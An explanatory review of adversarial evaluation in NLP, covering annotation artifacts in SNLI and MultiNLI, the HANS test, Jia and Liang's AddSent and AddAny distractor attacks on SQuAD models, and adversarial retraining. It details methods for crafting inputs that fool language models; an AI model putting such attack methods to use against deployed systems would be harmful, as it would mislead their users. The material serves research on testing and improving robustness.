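# Distractor sentences and human-in-the-loop adversarial data collection in natural language processing

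## Why did high benchmark scores not settle whether models understood text?

Adversarial testing in natural language processing means evaluating a language model on inputs chosen because the model is likely to get them wrong. The usual alternative is a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions with known answers. Researchers train a model on one part and test it on another. Between 2016 and 2019, scores on the best-known English reading benchmarks came close to those of human annotators, and in one case exceeded them. From 2017 on, researchers also built adversarial tests, first by adding a misleading sentence to a passage and later by paying people to write examples that fool a live model. Models with high benchmark scores failed many of these tests. Researchers then trained models on the examples that had fooled them, hoping to make the models more robust.

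### Two tasks and how researchers score them

In extractive question answering, a model answers a question about a passage by selecting a span of words from the passage. The standard dataset is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to write 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and to highlight each answer in the text. One paragraph describes precipitation as condensed water vapour that "falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?", and the right answer is "gravity". To discourage questions that repeated the passage's wording, the interface disabled copy and paste and showed workers a reminder to use their own words.

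Two scores are standard for this task. Exact match is the share of predictions that are identical to a reference answer given by a person. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Suppose the reference is "New York" and the model predicts "New York City". Two of the three predicted words occur in the reference, so precision is 2/3. Both reference words occur in the prediction, so recall is 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

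$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \frac{2}{3} \times 1}{\frac{2}{3} + 1} = 0.8$$

The same prediction scores 0 on exact match. Rajpurkar and colleagues ignored punctuation and articles, took the highest F1 across each question's reference answers, and averaged these scores over all questions. To estimate human performance, they scored one annotator's answers against the others', which gave 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1. Most mismatches were harmless, such as "monsoon trough" versus "movement of the monsoon trough".

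The other task is natural language inference (NLI). A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a collection of 570,152 such pairs. Workers saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For example, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport".

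*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) used much the same procedure to build MultiNLI, which has 433,000 pairs. Its premises come from ten genres, including telephone conversations, government reports and travel guides. Only five of the genres appear in the training data, so MultiNLI has a "matched" test set from those five and a "mismatched" one from the other five. *Lost in Inference* (2024) returns to both datasets to evaluate large language models.

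### The models

BiDAF is one of four models that appear often in this literature. Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016) designed it for question answering in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*. It computes which question words matter to each word of the passage and which passage words matter most to the question. A single BiDAF model reached 77.3% F1 on SQuAD's test set.

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained a general-purpose network on books and Wikipedia, mainly by hiding some of the words and having the network predict them. This stage, called pre-training, needs no labelled examples. In the next stage, fine-tuning, researchers add a small output layer and continue training the whole network on the labelled examples of one task, such as SQuAD, which takes a few hours at most on a single graphics processor. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues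 (2019) redid the pre-training. They found that BERT was "significantly undertrained" and that the same approach, with better-chosen settings, could match or beat every model published since BERT. In *ELECTRA* (2020), pre-training instead uses a small network to replace some of the words in a text, and the main network learns to detect the replacements. According to *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023), this method matches BERT with half the computation.

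BERT reached 93.2% F1 on SQuAD and 86.7% accuracy on MultiNLI. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives a human F1 of 91.2% for SQuAD's revised version, so BERT outscored people on this measure. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because the human score falls whenever two annotators disagree about where an answer should end, while a model can learn the annotators' usual choice from the training data. The more serious doubt was about how models arrived at their correct answers.

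### Labels without premises

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in a dataset without being what makes it right. Many shortcuts start as annotation artifacts, which are patterns that a dataset's writers introduce by accident. One way to look for shortcuts is to remove the part of the input that the task is supposed to require. For NLI, that means deleting the premise. Nobody can tell whether a sentence follows from a text they haven't seen, so accuracy should fall to about a third.

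Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, ran this experiment with fastText, a simple classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered bag of words and word pairs. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did the same independently with a neural network that reads the words in order. The two groups got similar results:

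| Dataset | Always guessing the commonest label | Hypothesis only, Gururangan and colleagues | Hypothesis only, Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (test set) | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% (development set) |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% (development set) |

The cues come from the way people write when they have to produce three sentences quickly. The easiest way to contradict a caption is to negate it, and Poliak and colleagues counted 52 occurrences of "Nobody" in SNLI hypotheses, all in contradictions. Another easy way is to say that someone is asleep. For an SNLI premise about a man inspecting a uniform, the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping". For entailment, workers used more general words, such as "animal" for a dog and "outdoors" for a beach. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions primed workers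 to do this, because they included the sample answer "There are animals outdoors". For neutral hypotheses, workers added a reason or a purpose, which made the sentences longer.

The problem is that "sleeping" rarely appears with another label. This doesn't make any single example wrong, since a sleeping man is not inspecting a uniform.

Some of what a hypothesis-only model learns is legitimate knowledge about the world, though the link between "Nobody" and contradiction is harder to defend. Poliak and colleagues tested such a model on ten datasets, and it did better on six of them than always choosing the most common label would. One of the six concerns the properties of participants in events. There the model correctly guessed that experts are sentient and that a campaign is not, which reflects knowledge about the world but not the inference the task was meant to test.

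These experiments tested datasets, which can contain shortcuts that a full model never uses. To test the models themselves, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. They concluded that such models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts". The gap supports this conclusion, but the hard examples may also be harder for other reasons, in which case a model that ignored the artifacts would show some gap too. The model must also have used the premise a good deal to score 72.7% on examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. Researchers still run this check. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), for example, does so with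 ELECTRA.

### HANS: a test aimed at one suspected shortcut

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested for shortcuts more directly, by guessing which one a model might have learned and writing examples on which it gives the wrong answer. The shortcut they mainly suspected was word overlap, the rule that if every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, the answer is entailment. The rule gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". It gives the wrong answer if the two nouns in the premise are swapped, because the words are the same but the premise no longer entails the hypothesis.

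Their test set, HANS, covers this rule and two narrower versions of it. Under one, the premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced". Under the other, the premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept". For each of the three rules, the researchers wrote ten sentence templates, five where the rule gives the right answer and five where it does not. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose a vocabulary in which any noun could plausibly go with any verb, so that the plausibility of a hypothesis would not reveal its label.

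They then fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI, where it scored 84%, and tested it on HANS. Its accuracy was between 95% and 99% on pairs where the rule gives the right answer. On pairs where the rule gives the wrong answer, its accuracy was 16% for general word overlap, 4% for unbroken stretches and 16% for grammatical units, while random guessing would give 50%. It scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object. Three older models mostly did worse. These 2019 results are for the smaller version of BERT, which has 110 million parameters, and they are weak evidence about the far larger models in use today.

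The examples are somewhat hard for people as well. Crowdworkers averaged 76% accuracy, even after the researchers excluded 105 of the 200 participants for failing simple control questions. Three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowdworkers were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%), so they do not appear to have been following an overlap rule.

BERT was probably capable of doing better. Earlier work had found that the same version of BERT did well on subject-verb agreement, which requires telling a verb's subject from its object. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the 392,702 training examples of MultiNLI, BERT's accuracy rose to 100% in every part of HANS. But if the added pairs included passive sentences with only one of the two labels, BERT scored 0% on passives with the other label, so it seems to have replaced one crude rule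 with another.

### Why a test from the same source misses this

In the MultiNLI training set, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs for which the overlap rule gives the right answer and 261 for which it gives the wrong one, so the rule is right 89% of the time when it applies. The 261 exceptions make up fewer than one in a thousand of all training pairs. If the test set has the same proportions, a model that gets every exception wrong loses less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, which is too little to notice on a leaderboard.

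Any shortcut of this kind works about as often on the test examples as on the training examples, because the same workers wrote both sets, following the same instructions. A high test score therefore shows that the model predicts labels well for examples from this source, but not whether it does so by reading both sentences or by spotting "Nobody".

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI's development set, but their scores on the subject-object swaps from HANS ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. The benchmark scores therefore did not show which copies would handle the swaps better.

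Testing on new topics does not fix this by itself. MultiNLI's mismatched test has premises from genres absent from the training data, yet the fastText classifier scored less than two points lower there. The artifacts were in the hypotheses, which workers had written in the same way as those in the training data.

### Three things that "robustness" can mean

Researchers who met these results wanted more robust models, but they used the word for three different measurements.

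**Accuracy on adversarial inputs** is a score on a fixed set of examples built to make models fail. Two such sets are HANS and a copy of SQuAD with a misleading sentence added to each passage.

**Accuracy on out-of-domain tests** is a score on examples that differ from the training data in source or style but were not designed to mislead the model. Williams and colleagues report that ESIM, an NLI model, scored 86.7% on SNLI after training on SNLI, but 60.7% after training on MultiNLI.

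Researchers measure a model's resistance to a person trying to fool it by how often that person succeeds. The person writes an example, sees the model's answer, and tries again if the model was right. Annotators wrote the Adversarial NLI dataset this way.

A model can improve on one of these measures and barely improve on another. After extra training raised BERT's score on HANS to 100%, its MultiNLI accuracy went from 84.1% to 84.4%. McCoy and colleagues also tested the retrained model on an outside set of comparisons, such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog, where word overlap is again misleading but the vocabulary and grammar are different. Accuracy on the misleading pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. A perfect score on HANS is even weaker evidence of how a model would do against a live opponent, who can see that it now handles swapped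 subjects and objects and can try something that none of the thirty templates covers.

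## How did one added sentence break reading-comprehension models?

HANS consists of newly written sentence pairs. An older kind of adversarial test makes a small change to the input of benchmark examples that a model already answers correctly. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added one sentence to the end of each SQuAD passage, kept the question and correct answer the same, and checked whether the model's answer changed.

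According to one passage about Super Bowl 50, the previous record for the oldest quarterback in a Super Bowl belonged to John Elway, who won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. When asked "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?", an ensemble of BiDAF models (several copies whose predictions are combined) correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The ensemble changed its answer to "Jeff Dean", although the new sentence is about a different man, a different number and a game that doesn't exist.

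The best SQuAD system at the time scored 84.7% F1, less than seven points below the human score. But earlier work had argued that a system could answer many SQuAD questions by finding a phrase of the right type, such as a person's name for a "who" question, near words from the question. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) cites several studies that found this shortcut in question-answering datasets. As with the shortcuts in NLI, an average score can hide this one, but a misleading sentence makes it give the wrong answer.

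### Adversarial accuracy

Each SQuAD example consists of a passage $p$, a question $q$ and a correct answer $a$. Let $f$ be a model, and let $v$ be the F1 score of its answer on one example. The usual score of a model is the average of $v$ over the test set. Jia and Liang define an adversary $A$ as a function that takes an example, and optionally the model, and returns a changed example. Adversarial accuracy is the average F1 on the changed examples:

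$$\mathrm{Adv}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|} \sum_{(p,q,a) \in D_{\text{test}}} v\big(A(p,q,a,f),\, f\big)$$

This number describes a model against one particular adversary, and the same model will score lower against an adversary that searches harder.

The adversary's new example must be valid, meaning that a person would still judge the given answer correct. Otherwise the adversary could delete the answer from the passage, and the model's failure would mean nothing. The new example must also be close to the original. Jia and Liang do not define closeness in general, but their attacks only add text to the original passage.

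The idea came from image recognition, where researchers had fooled models with changes too small for people to see. In their talk on the paper, Jia and Liang showed an example of a model identifying a picture as a panda with 58% confidence, then as a gibbon with 99% confidence after someone adds a faint pattern of noise. Such a model is oversensitive because it changes its answer even though the content of the picture is the same.

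The equivalent for text would be to paraphrase the passage, but programs could not do this reliably because most edits to a sentence change its meaning. Jia and Liang used this fact to test for the opposite weakness, which they called overstability. "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" differs from "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" by only two words, but it is not about Tesla. An overstable model treats the two sentences as equivalent.

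"Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems" calls its choice to put the new sentence last "somewhat arbitrary". Readers expect the first sentence of a paragraph to introduce its topic, so a distractor there would look out of place. A distractor in the middle could separate a pronoun from the person it refers to.

### How AddSent writes a distractor sentence

Jia and Liang's main attack, AddSent, produces a grammatical sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it. They illustrate it with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

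1. The program changes the question so that it asks about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings. It replaces names and numbers with the nearest suitable word in GloVe, a set of word vectors in which words with similar uses lie close together. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign", which gives "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" If the program finds no word to change, it leaves the whole example as it was.

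2. It chooses a fake answer of the same type as the correct one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types and assigned one fake answer to each by hand. For people, it is "Jeff Dean". The correct answer here is a proper noun that the software does not recognize as a name of any particular kind, and for that type the fake answer is "Central Park".

3. It combines the changed question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 handwritten grammar rules. The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."

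4. Crowdworkers repair the statement, which is often clumsy. For the Tesla passage, the program produced "Tadakatsu moved the city of Chicago to in 1881". Five workers edit each statement separately, and three others remove any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the correct answer.

This leaves up to five approved sentences. AddSent tries each on the model and keeps the one that leads to the worst answer. If the workers approved none, the original example stays in the test unchanged, which slightly raises the model's score.

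### Three variants, and the access they need

AddOneSent picks one of the approved sentences at random and never consults the model, so every model gets the same test.

AddAny drops the requirement that the added text be grammatical. It looks for any ten words that make the model fail. It starts with ten random words from the 1,000 most frequent in the Brown corpus, a standard collection of English text. Then it goes through the ten positions in random order. At each position it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question, and it keeps whichever word lowers the model's expected F1 the most. If $s$ is the added text and $\hat{a}$ stands for each answer the model could give, the expected F1 is

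$$\sum_{\hat{a}} P_f(\hat{a} \mid p+s,\, q)\; F_1(\hat{a}, a)$$

The search needs these probabilities because replacing a single word seldom changes the model's top answer. The probabilities show whether a replacement has made a wrong answer slightly more likely, and several such replacements can together make the model answer incorrectly.

For a question of ten different words, one pass queries the model about 300 times, trying 30 candidate words at each of ten positions. AddAny makes up to six passes. If it has not succeeded after three, it starts four more random sequences and searches them all in parallel. It stops when the model's top answer shares no words with the correct one.

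In their talk, Jia and Liang used the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", whose correct answer is "Prague". The search starts with the words "heavy industry art countries applied design theory even medical process" and ends with "what 30 city 1880 what move city city medical move". BiDAF then answers "medical".

AddCommon runs the same search but tries only common words. Jia and Liang included it to test whether they could distract a model without repeating the question's words.

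| Attack | What it adds | What it needs from the model |
|---|---|---|
| AddOneSent | One approved sentence, picked at random | Nothing |
| AddSent | The most damaging of up to five approved sentences | Its answer to each version |
| AddAny | Ten words, common ones or from the question | Its answer probabilities, for thousands of versions |
| AddCommon | Ten common words | Its answer probabilities, for thousands of versions |

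### How far the scores fell

Because AddAny and AddCommon are so slow, Jia and Liang used 1,000 random examples from SQuAD's development set. While designing the attacks, they worked with four systems: BiDAF and another neural network called Match-LSTM, each as a single model and as an ensemble. The F1 scores were:

| | Match-LSTM, single | Match-LSTM, ensemble | BiDAF, single | BiDAF, ensemble |
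|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 71.4 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 80.0 |
| AddOneSent | 39.0 | 41.8 | 45.7 | 46.9 |
| AddSent | 27.3 | 29.4 | 34.3 | 34.2 |
| AddCommon | 38.9 | 51.0 | 41.7 | 52.6 |
| AddAny | 7.6 | 11.7 | 4.8 | 2.7 |

The average was 31.3 under AddSent, 46.1 under AddCommon and 6.7 under AddAny. An adversary with enough queries could therefore make these models fail on almost any question. The ensembles also helped little. The BiDAF ensemble beat the single model by 4.5 points on the original passages, but the two were level under AddSent.

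To test whether AddSent worked beyond the four models it was designed around, Jia and Liang ran it on twelve other published models that they had not used during development. These averaged about 38 F1, which was somewhat better than the first four but half their usual score. Across all sixteen models, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. All sixteen date from 2017 or earlier, so the figures describe the models of that time.

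The attack also changed the models' ranking. Dynamic Chunk Reader ranked second to last on the original passages, with 69.3, but eighth under AddSent, ahead of the BiDAF ensemble. The two versions of Mnemonic Reader scored highest under AddSent, with 46.6 and 46.2, about six points above the next best model. Jia and Liang suggest that Mnemonic Reader did better because it has a layer that relates distant parts of the passage to each other, which could help it find all the evidence for the correct answer and assign that answer higher confidence. Jia and Liang did not test this explanation, for example by removing the layer.

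### People on the same passages

These results would mean little if the added sentences also misled people, so Jia and Liang gave each passage and question to three crowdworkers and took the majority answer. People scored 92.6 F1 on the original passages, 79.5 under AddSent and 89.2 under AddOneSent.

The AddSent figure exaggerates how much the added sentences confused people. AddSent keeps the worst result out of up to five versions, and people sometimes make mistakes that have nothing to do with the added sentence. Suppose a group of three workers makes an unrelated mistake on 5% of passages. Over five independent attempts, the chance of at least one such mistake is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%. The models always give the same answer to the same input, so they don't make random mistakes.

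AddOneSent is the fairer comparison because it uses a single version. People lost 3.4 points on it, while the sixteen models lost about 29 on average, falling from 75.4 to 46.6. The models' drop is smaller than on AddSent, but it is still more than eight times the human loss, and AddOneSent caused it without querying any model.

Models and people also made different kinds of errors. Jia and Liang looked at cases where the original answer was correct but the answer under AddSent was wrong. The four main models had picked words from the added sentence in 96.6% of these cases. People had done so in only 27.3%, so most of their errors were probably ordinary mistakes.

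### What the failures had in common

To check that the attack produced valid examples, Jia and Liang read 100 of the added sentences that had fooled the BiDAF ensemble. Only one sentence could count as an answer to the question; the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which left the meaning too close to the original. Seven had small grammatical errors, as in "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters." They also checked 100 of AddAny's successes and found none that contradicted the correct answer, as expected, because AddAny's text contains no claims.

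Of the 100 AddSent sentences, 75 had a changed name, 33 an antonym and 17 a changed number or date; some had more than one of these. One question was "How does Kenya curb corruption?" When the passage ended with "Tanzania is curbing corruption", the model answered "corruption", even though the added sentence was about the wrong country and did not describe a method.

Jia and Liang then compared these failures with the cases in which the model kept its correct answer. Exact wording shared between the question and the original passage seemed to protect the model, as did a short question. Among the BiDAF ensemble's successes, 41.5% of the questions shared a sequence of four words with the passage, compared with 21.0% among its failures. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the successes and 11.8% of the failures.

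The effect of length follows from how AddSent works. The program always changes at least one word of the question, which can remove most of the resemblance when the question is short but leaves many other words for the added sentence to repeat when it is long. One would expect both patterns if the model chose between sentences largely by how closely each resembles the question.

### Do the same examples fool other models?

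If AddSent exploits a weakness that many models share, a sentence chosen to fool one of them should also fool the others. Jia and Liang took the examples that each attack had built against one of the four main systems and tested them on the other three. Averaging their results gives:

| Attack | F1 of the model that the attack targeted | F1 of the other three models |
|---|---|---|
| AddSent | 31.3 | 36.1 |
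| AddAny | 6.7 | 51.0 |

AddSent examples chosen against one model lose little of their effect on another. For every pair of models, these examples were also harder than AddOneSent's randomly chosen sentences, so some of the approved sentences are more misleading than others for all four systems.

AddAny is far more specific to its target model. Word sequences built against the single Match-LSTM model cut that model's score to 7.6, but the BiDAF ensemble still scored 60.9 on them. The examples transferred best between closely related models, and those built against the BiDAF ensemble reduced the single BiDAF model's score to 25.0. Even unrelated models scored well below their usual 71 to 80 on AddAny's examples, so the examples do transfer to some extent. But much of the fall to 6.7 must come from peculiarities of the individual model, which a search with thousands of queries can exploit.

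### How much of this is word matching?

Jia and Liang conclude that the models could not tell a sentence that answers the question from one that only shares words with it. Most of their evidence fits this conclusion, but it comes from comparing successes with failures after the fact. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018), Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues tested the explanation more closely by examining which words of the question a model relies on.

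They used a technique called integrated gradients to study a newer SQuAD model with an F1 score of 84.6%. The technique starts from an empty question and moves in small steps towards the real one. At each step, it records how strongly the probability of the model's answer responds to each word, and the total over all steps measures how much that word contributed to the answer. If the model works by matching words, a distractor sentence should succeed more often when it keeps the question words that contributed most.

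Mudrakarta and colleagues examined 1,000 AddSent examples that the model had answered correctly before the attack. The added sentence caused a wrong answer in 508 of them. The attack succeeded in 37% of the examples where the added sentence lacked an important noun or adjective from the question, and in 60% of the rest.

The researchers also edited some distractors by hand. For a question about Victoria's economic rank in Australia, the word "Australia" had a large influence on the model's answer. The model ignored a distractor about Adelaide's rank in New Zealand, but it answered wrongly when they changed "New Zealand" back to "Australia" and moved the sentence to the start of the passage. This case is not conclusive by itself because they changed two things. In another case, they changed only a place name, from "Bracco" to "Melfi", the town in the question, and that attack also began to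 work.

Word matching explains a good deal, though an attack still succeeded more than a third of the time when an important word was missing. Some of those sentences may have repeated enough of the less important words. It is also hard to separate the effect of word matching from that of answer type, because AddSent's sentences match the question's words and always contain a fake answer of the right type. The AddAny example suggests that the right type is not essential, since the wrong answer there was "medical" when the question asked for a city.

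AddCommon's effect is harder to explain this way, since it is not designed to repeat the question's words. In some of Jia and Liang's examples, one can still guess at a reason. Asked where someone claimed a blueprint was stored, BiDAF answered "near policy", perhaps because "near" often begins a description of a place. Another question asked which act sets the standard for judging the sanity of members of the Scottish Parliament. Adding the words "english our programs industry religion size ran maybe leave poor" changed BiDAF's answer from the correct act to the British Nationality Act 1981, which the original passage mentions in a different context.

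In this example, the model did not take its answer from the added text, and the nonsense does not resemble a relevant sentence. The error looks more like the oversensitivity in the panda example, where meaningless noise changes the output. AddAny may partly exploit the same weakness, which would help explain why its examples transfer so poorly. The fall to 6.7 therefore does not measure overstability alone. AddSent and AddOneSent are better evidence of overstability because their added sentences are grammatical and clearly about something else.

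### The same place, and an odd kind of sentence

The attack does not seem to require the added sentence to be at the end of the passage. Models might have been drawn to the end whatever it contained, since *Look at the First Sentence* (2020) found that question-answering models very easily learn to use an answer's position as a cue. But Jia and Liang also built a variant of AddSent that puts the sentence at the beginning and uses different fake answers, and an ordinary BiDAF model scored 34.3 on it, compared with 34.8 on the standard version. This evidence is limited because it comes from a single model and the variant changed two things at once.

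The distractor's fixed position matters more once a model has trained on such examples. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) reports that a model can then learn to ignore the last sentence.

It is less clear how well the results apply to ordinary text. Few writers would end a paragraph about one company with an unrelated claim about Central Park. The added sentences also follow a pattern. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) notes that they never contain a number or pronoun from the question. In a normal Wikipedia paragraph, the sentence that shares the most words with a question is usually the one that answers it, so training on such paragraphs does little to teach a model to check whether the sentence is about the right person or year.

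Jia (2020), in *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems*, traces the problem to the design of SQuAD. Every question in the dataset has an answer in its passage, so a model only needs to find the span that seems most related to the question. It never has to decide whether the passage supports that answer, as natural language inference requires. On this view, the models failed mainly because their training never required them to check for support, and the experiments don't show whether they could have learned to do so.

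*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which requires models to decide whether a passage answers the question. It added over 50,000 unanswerable questions that crowdworkers wrote to look like answerable ones. A strong system that scored 86% F1 on the original SQuAD reached only 66% on the new version. The first step of AddSent produces similar questions, such as "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?", which the passage about ABC can't answer. The passages in SQuAD 2.0 are ordinary Wikipedia paragraphs, so the lower score can't be explained by artificial text added to them. But the questions are deliberately misleading, and Jia later acknowledged that real users might not ask them.

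He found a more natural source of distractors in web search. Nearly every page on the web is irrelevant to any given question, and most of these pages are easy to reject. But to return a correct page first, a search engine has to rank it above even the irrelevant page that most resembles an answer. Among so many pages, a convincing distractor is likely to exist already, without anyone having written it to mislead the system.

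## Did retraining or larger models cure the weakness to irrelevant sentences?

If models failed because SQuAD never required them to check whether a sentence is about the right person or year, examples that do require it might teach them. Jia and Liang tried this with BiDAF. Having crowdworkers repair a distractor sentence for every training example would have cost too much, so the researchers used the program's raw output, grammatical errors included. They trained one BiDAF model from scratch on the original examples plus a copy of each with a distractor sentence, and a second model on the originals alone. The F1 scores were:

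| Test | Trained on original data | Trained on original data and distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Retraining removed most of the problem on AddSent and lowered the score on ordinary passages by less than a point. AddSentMod puts the distractor at the beginning and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean". A model that had learned to compare the distractor with the question should handle both versions about equally well, but the retrained model scored only five points higher on AddSentMod than the model trained without distractors.

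Jia and Liang concluded that the model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject AddSent's usual fake answers. Both rules were very reliable during training because the last sentence of an altered passage never contained the answer, and any question about a person came with the same wrong name. BERT did something similar when McCoy and colleagues trained it on passive sentences that all had the same label.

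### Distractors in random places

AddSentMod alone can't show which of the two cues, position or fake answer, the model had relied on. In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang and Bansal separated the cues and tried to remove both. Their program, AddSentDiverse, inserts the distractor at a random point in the passage and picks each fake answer at random from all of SQuAD's answers of the right type. A fake city is then the correct answer to some other question, so the model cannot learn to reject it by name.

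They trained a stronger model than Jia and Liang had, a version of BiDAF with an extra attention layer and with ELMo, a set of pre-trained word representations that take a word's context into account. In January 2018 it was the third-best single model on the SQuAD leaderboard. Examples with distractors made up 20% of its training data. The columns of the next table are different test sets, and all figures are F1 scores:

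| Training data | Original passages | AddSent (end) | Same, at the front | Same, random place | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

The middle row shows how much each cue mattered. Moving the distractor from the end to the front lowered the AddSent-trained model's score by 27.6 points, and changing the fake answers lowered it by another 5.1. The model had therefore mainly learned where distractors appear. Wang and Bansal found the same pattern when they trained a model on distractors that always came first. It scored 79.8 when the test distractor also came first and 60.2 when it came last.

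The model trained on AddSentDiverse lost only about six points on AddSentMod, while the one trained on AddSent lost 37. This is good evidence that varied training data can keep a model from learning the two bad rules. It is weaker evidence that the model learned to check a sentence against the question, because every test set in the table comes from essentially the same program. A model could learn to recognize that program's sentences wherever they appear, and the main experiments include no distractors from another source to test for this.

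Wang and Bansal also addressed a weakness in the model's word vectors. Antonyms such as "domestic" and "foreign" tend to have similar vectors because they appear in similar contexts. The researchers gave the model two features for each question word, which record whether the passage contains a synonym or an antonym of it listed in WordNet. Each passage word got the same two features, based on the question. With AddSentDiverse training, the features raised F1 from 77.0 to 78.9 on AddSent and from 83.5 to 84.5 on ordinary passages.

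They argue that a model needs adversarial examples to learn to use such features, since it can usually ignore an antonym and still answer an ordinary SQuAD question correctly. The scores on ordinary passages fit this argument, because the features did not change them without adversarial training. The AddSent scores fit it less well, because the features added about two points with or without adversarial training.

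Distractors caused only a minority of the final model's errors on AddSent. Of its 138 wrong answers, 88 were to questions it also got wrong on the original passage. In 46 cases it still took its answer from the distractor, mostly where the distractor differed from the question by a name, or where the program had accidentally produced a sentence that did answer the question.

### BERT did better, but still lost 30 points

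Pre-training on large amounts of text might have solved the problem without special training data. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training*, tested the larger version of BERT on Jia and Liang's distractors and compared it with two models that do not use BERT. One was a later version of Mnemonic Reader, the most robust model in the 2017 tests. The other, KAR, uses WordNet to relate words in the question to words in the passage. In this table, BiDAF's scores are from Jia and Liang:

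| Model | Ordinary SQuAD | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF, single | 75.5 | 45.7 | 34.3 |
| Reinforced Mnemonic Reader | 86.6 | 67.0 | 58.5 |
| KAR | 83.5 | 72.3 | 60.1 |
| BERT | 91.4 | 71.1 | 61.0 |
| BERT with gradient-based training | 92.4 | 72.5 | 63.5 |

BERT's 61.0 on AddSent is far above BiDAF's score, but the distractors still lowered its score by 30 points. KAR, which scored eight points below BERT on ordinary passages, came within a point of it on AddSent and beat it on AddOneSent. Pre-training had clearly made models better at SQuAD, but most of the weakness to distractors remained.

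The last row of the table tests a different kind of adversarial training, one that adds no sentences at all. Researchers took it over from image recognition, where it makes models less sensitive to small amounts of noise. A language model represents each word of its input as a vector, and one can shift these vectors slightly just as one can alter the pixels of a picture. At each training step, the method works as follows:

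1. It computes the model's loss $L$, a measure of how wrong its answer is, and the gradient $g = \nabla_x L$, the direction in which changing the word vectors $x$ would increase the loss fastest.
2. It shifts the vectors a small distance $\epsilon$ in that direction, by $r = \epsilon\, g / \lVert g \rVert$.
3. It trains the model to give the right answer both for $x$ and for $x + r$.

For SQuAD, Yang and colleagues made the shift 1% as long as the original input vector. For the version in the table, they also used unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0 without their labels, and trained the model to keep its predictions stable when the vectors shift.

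This raised F1 by 1.0 on ordinary SQuAD, 1.4 on AddOneSent and 2.5 on AddSent. AddSent scores rose the most but also had much more room for improvement. The method removed only about 6% of the model's shortfall on AddSent, compared with more than a tenth on ordinary SQuAD. Yang and colleagues attribute the better adversarial scores largely to better accuracy in general.

One reason may be that the method trains against oversensitivity, while distractor sentences exploit the opposite weakness, overstability. The method did improve performance on passages with many rare words. On SQuAD 2.0, it added 2.2 points where rare words were most frequent and 0.9 points where they were least frequent.

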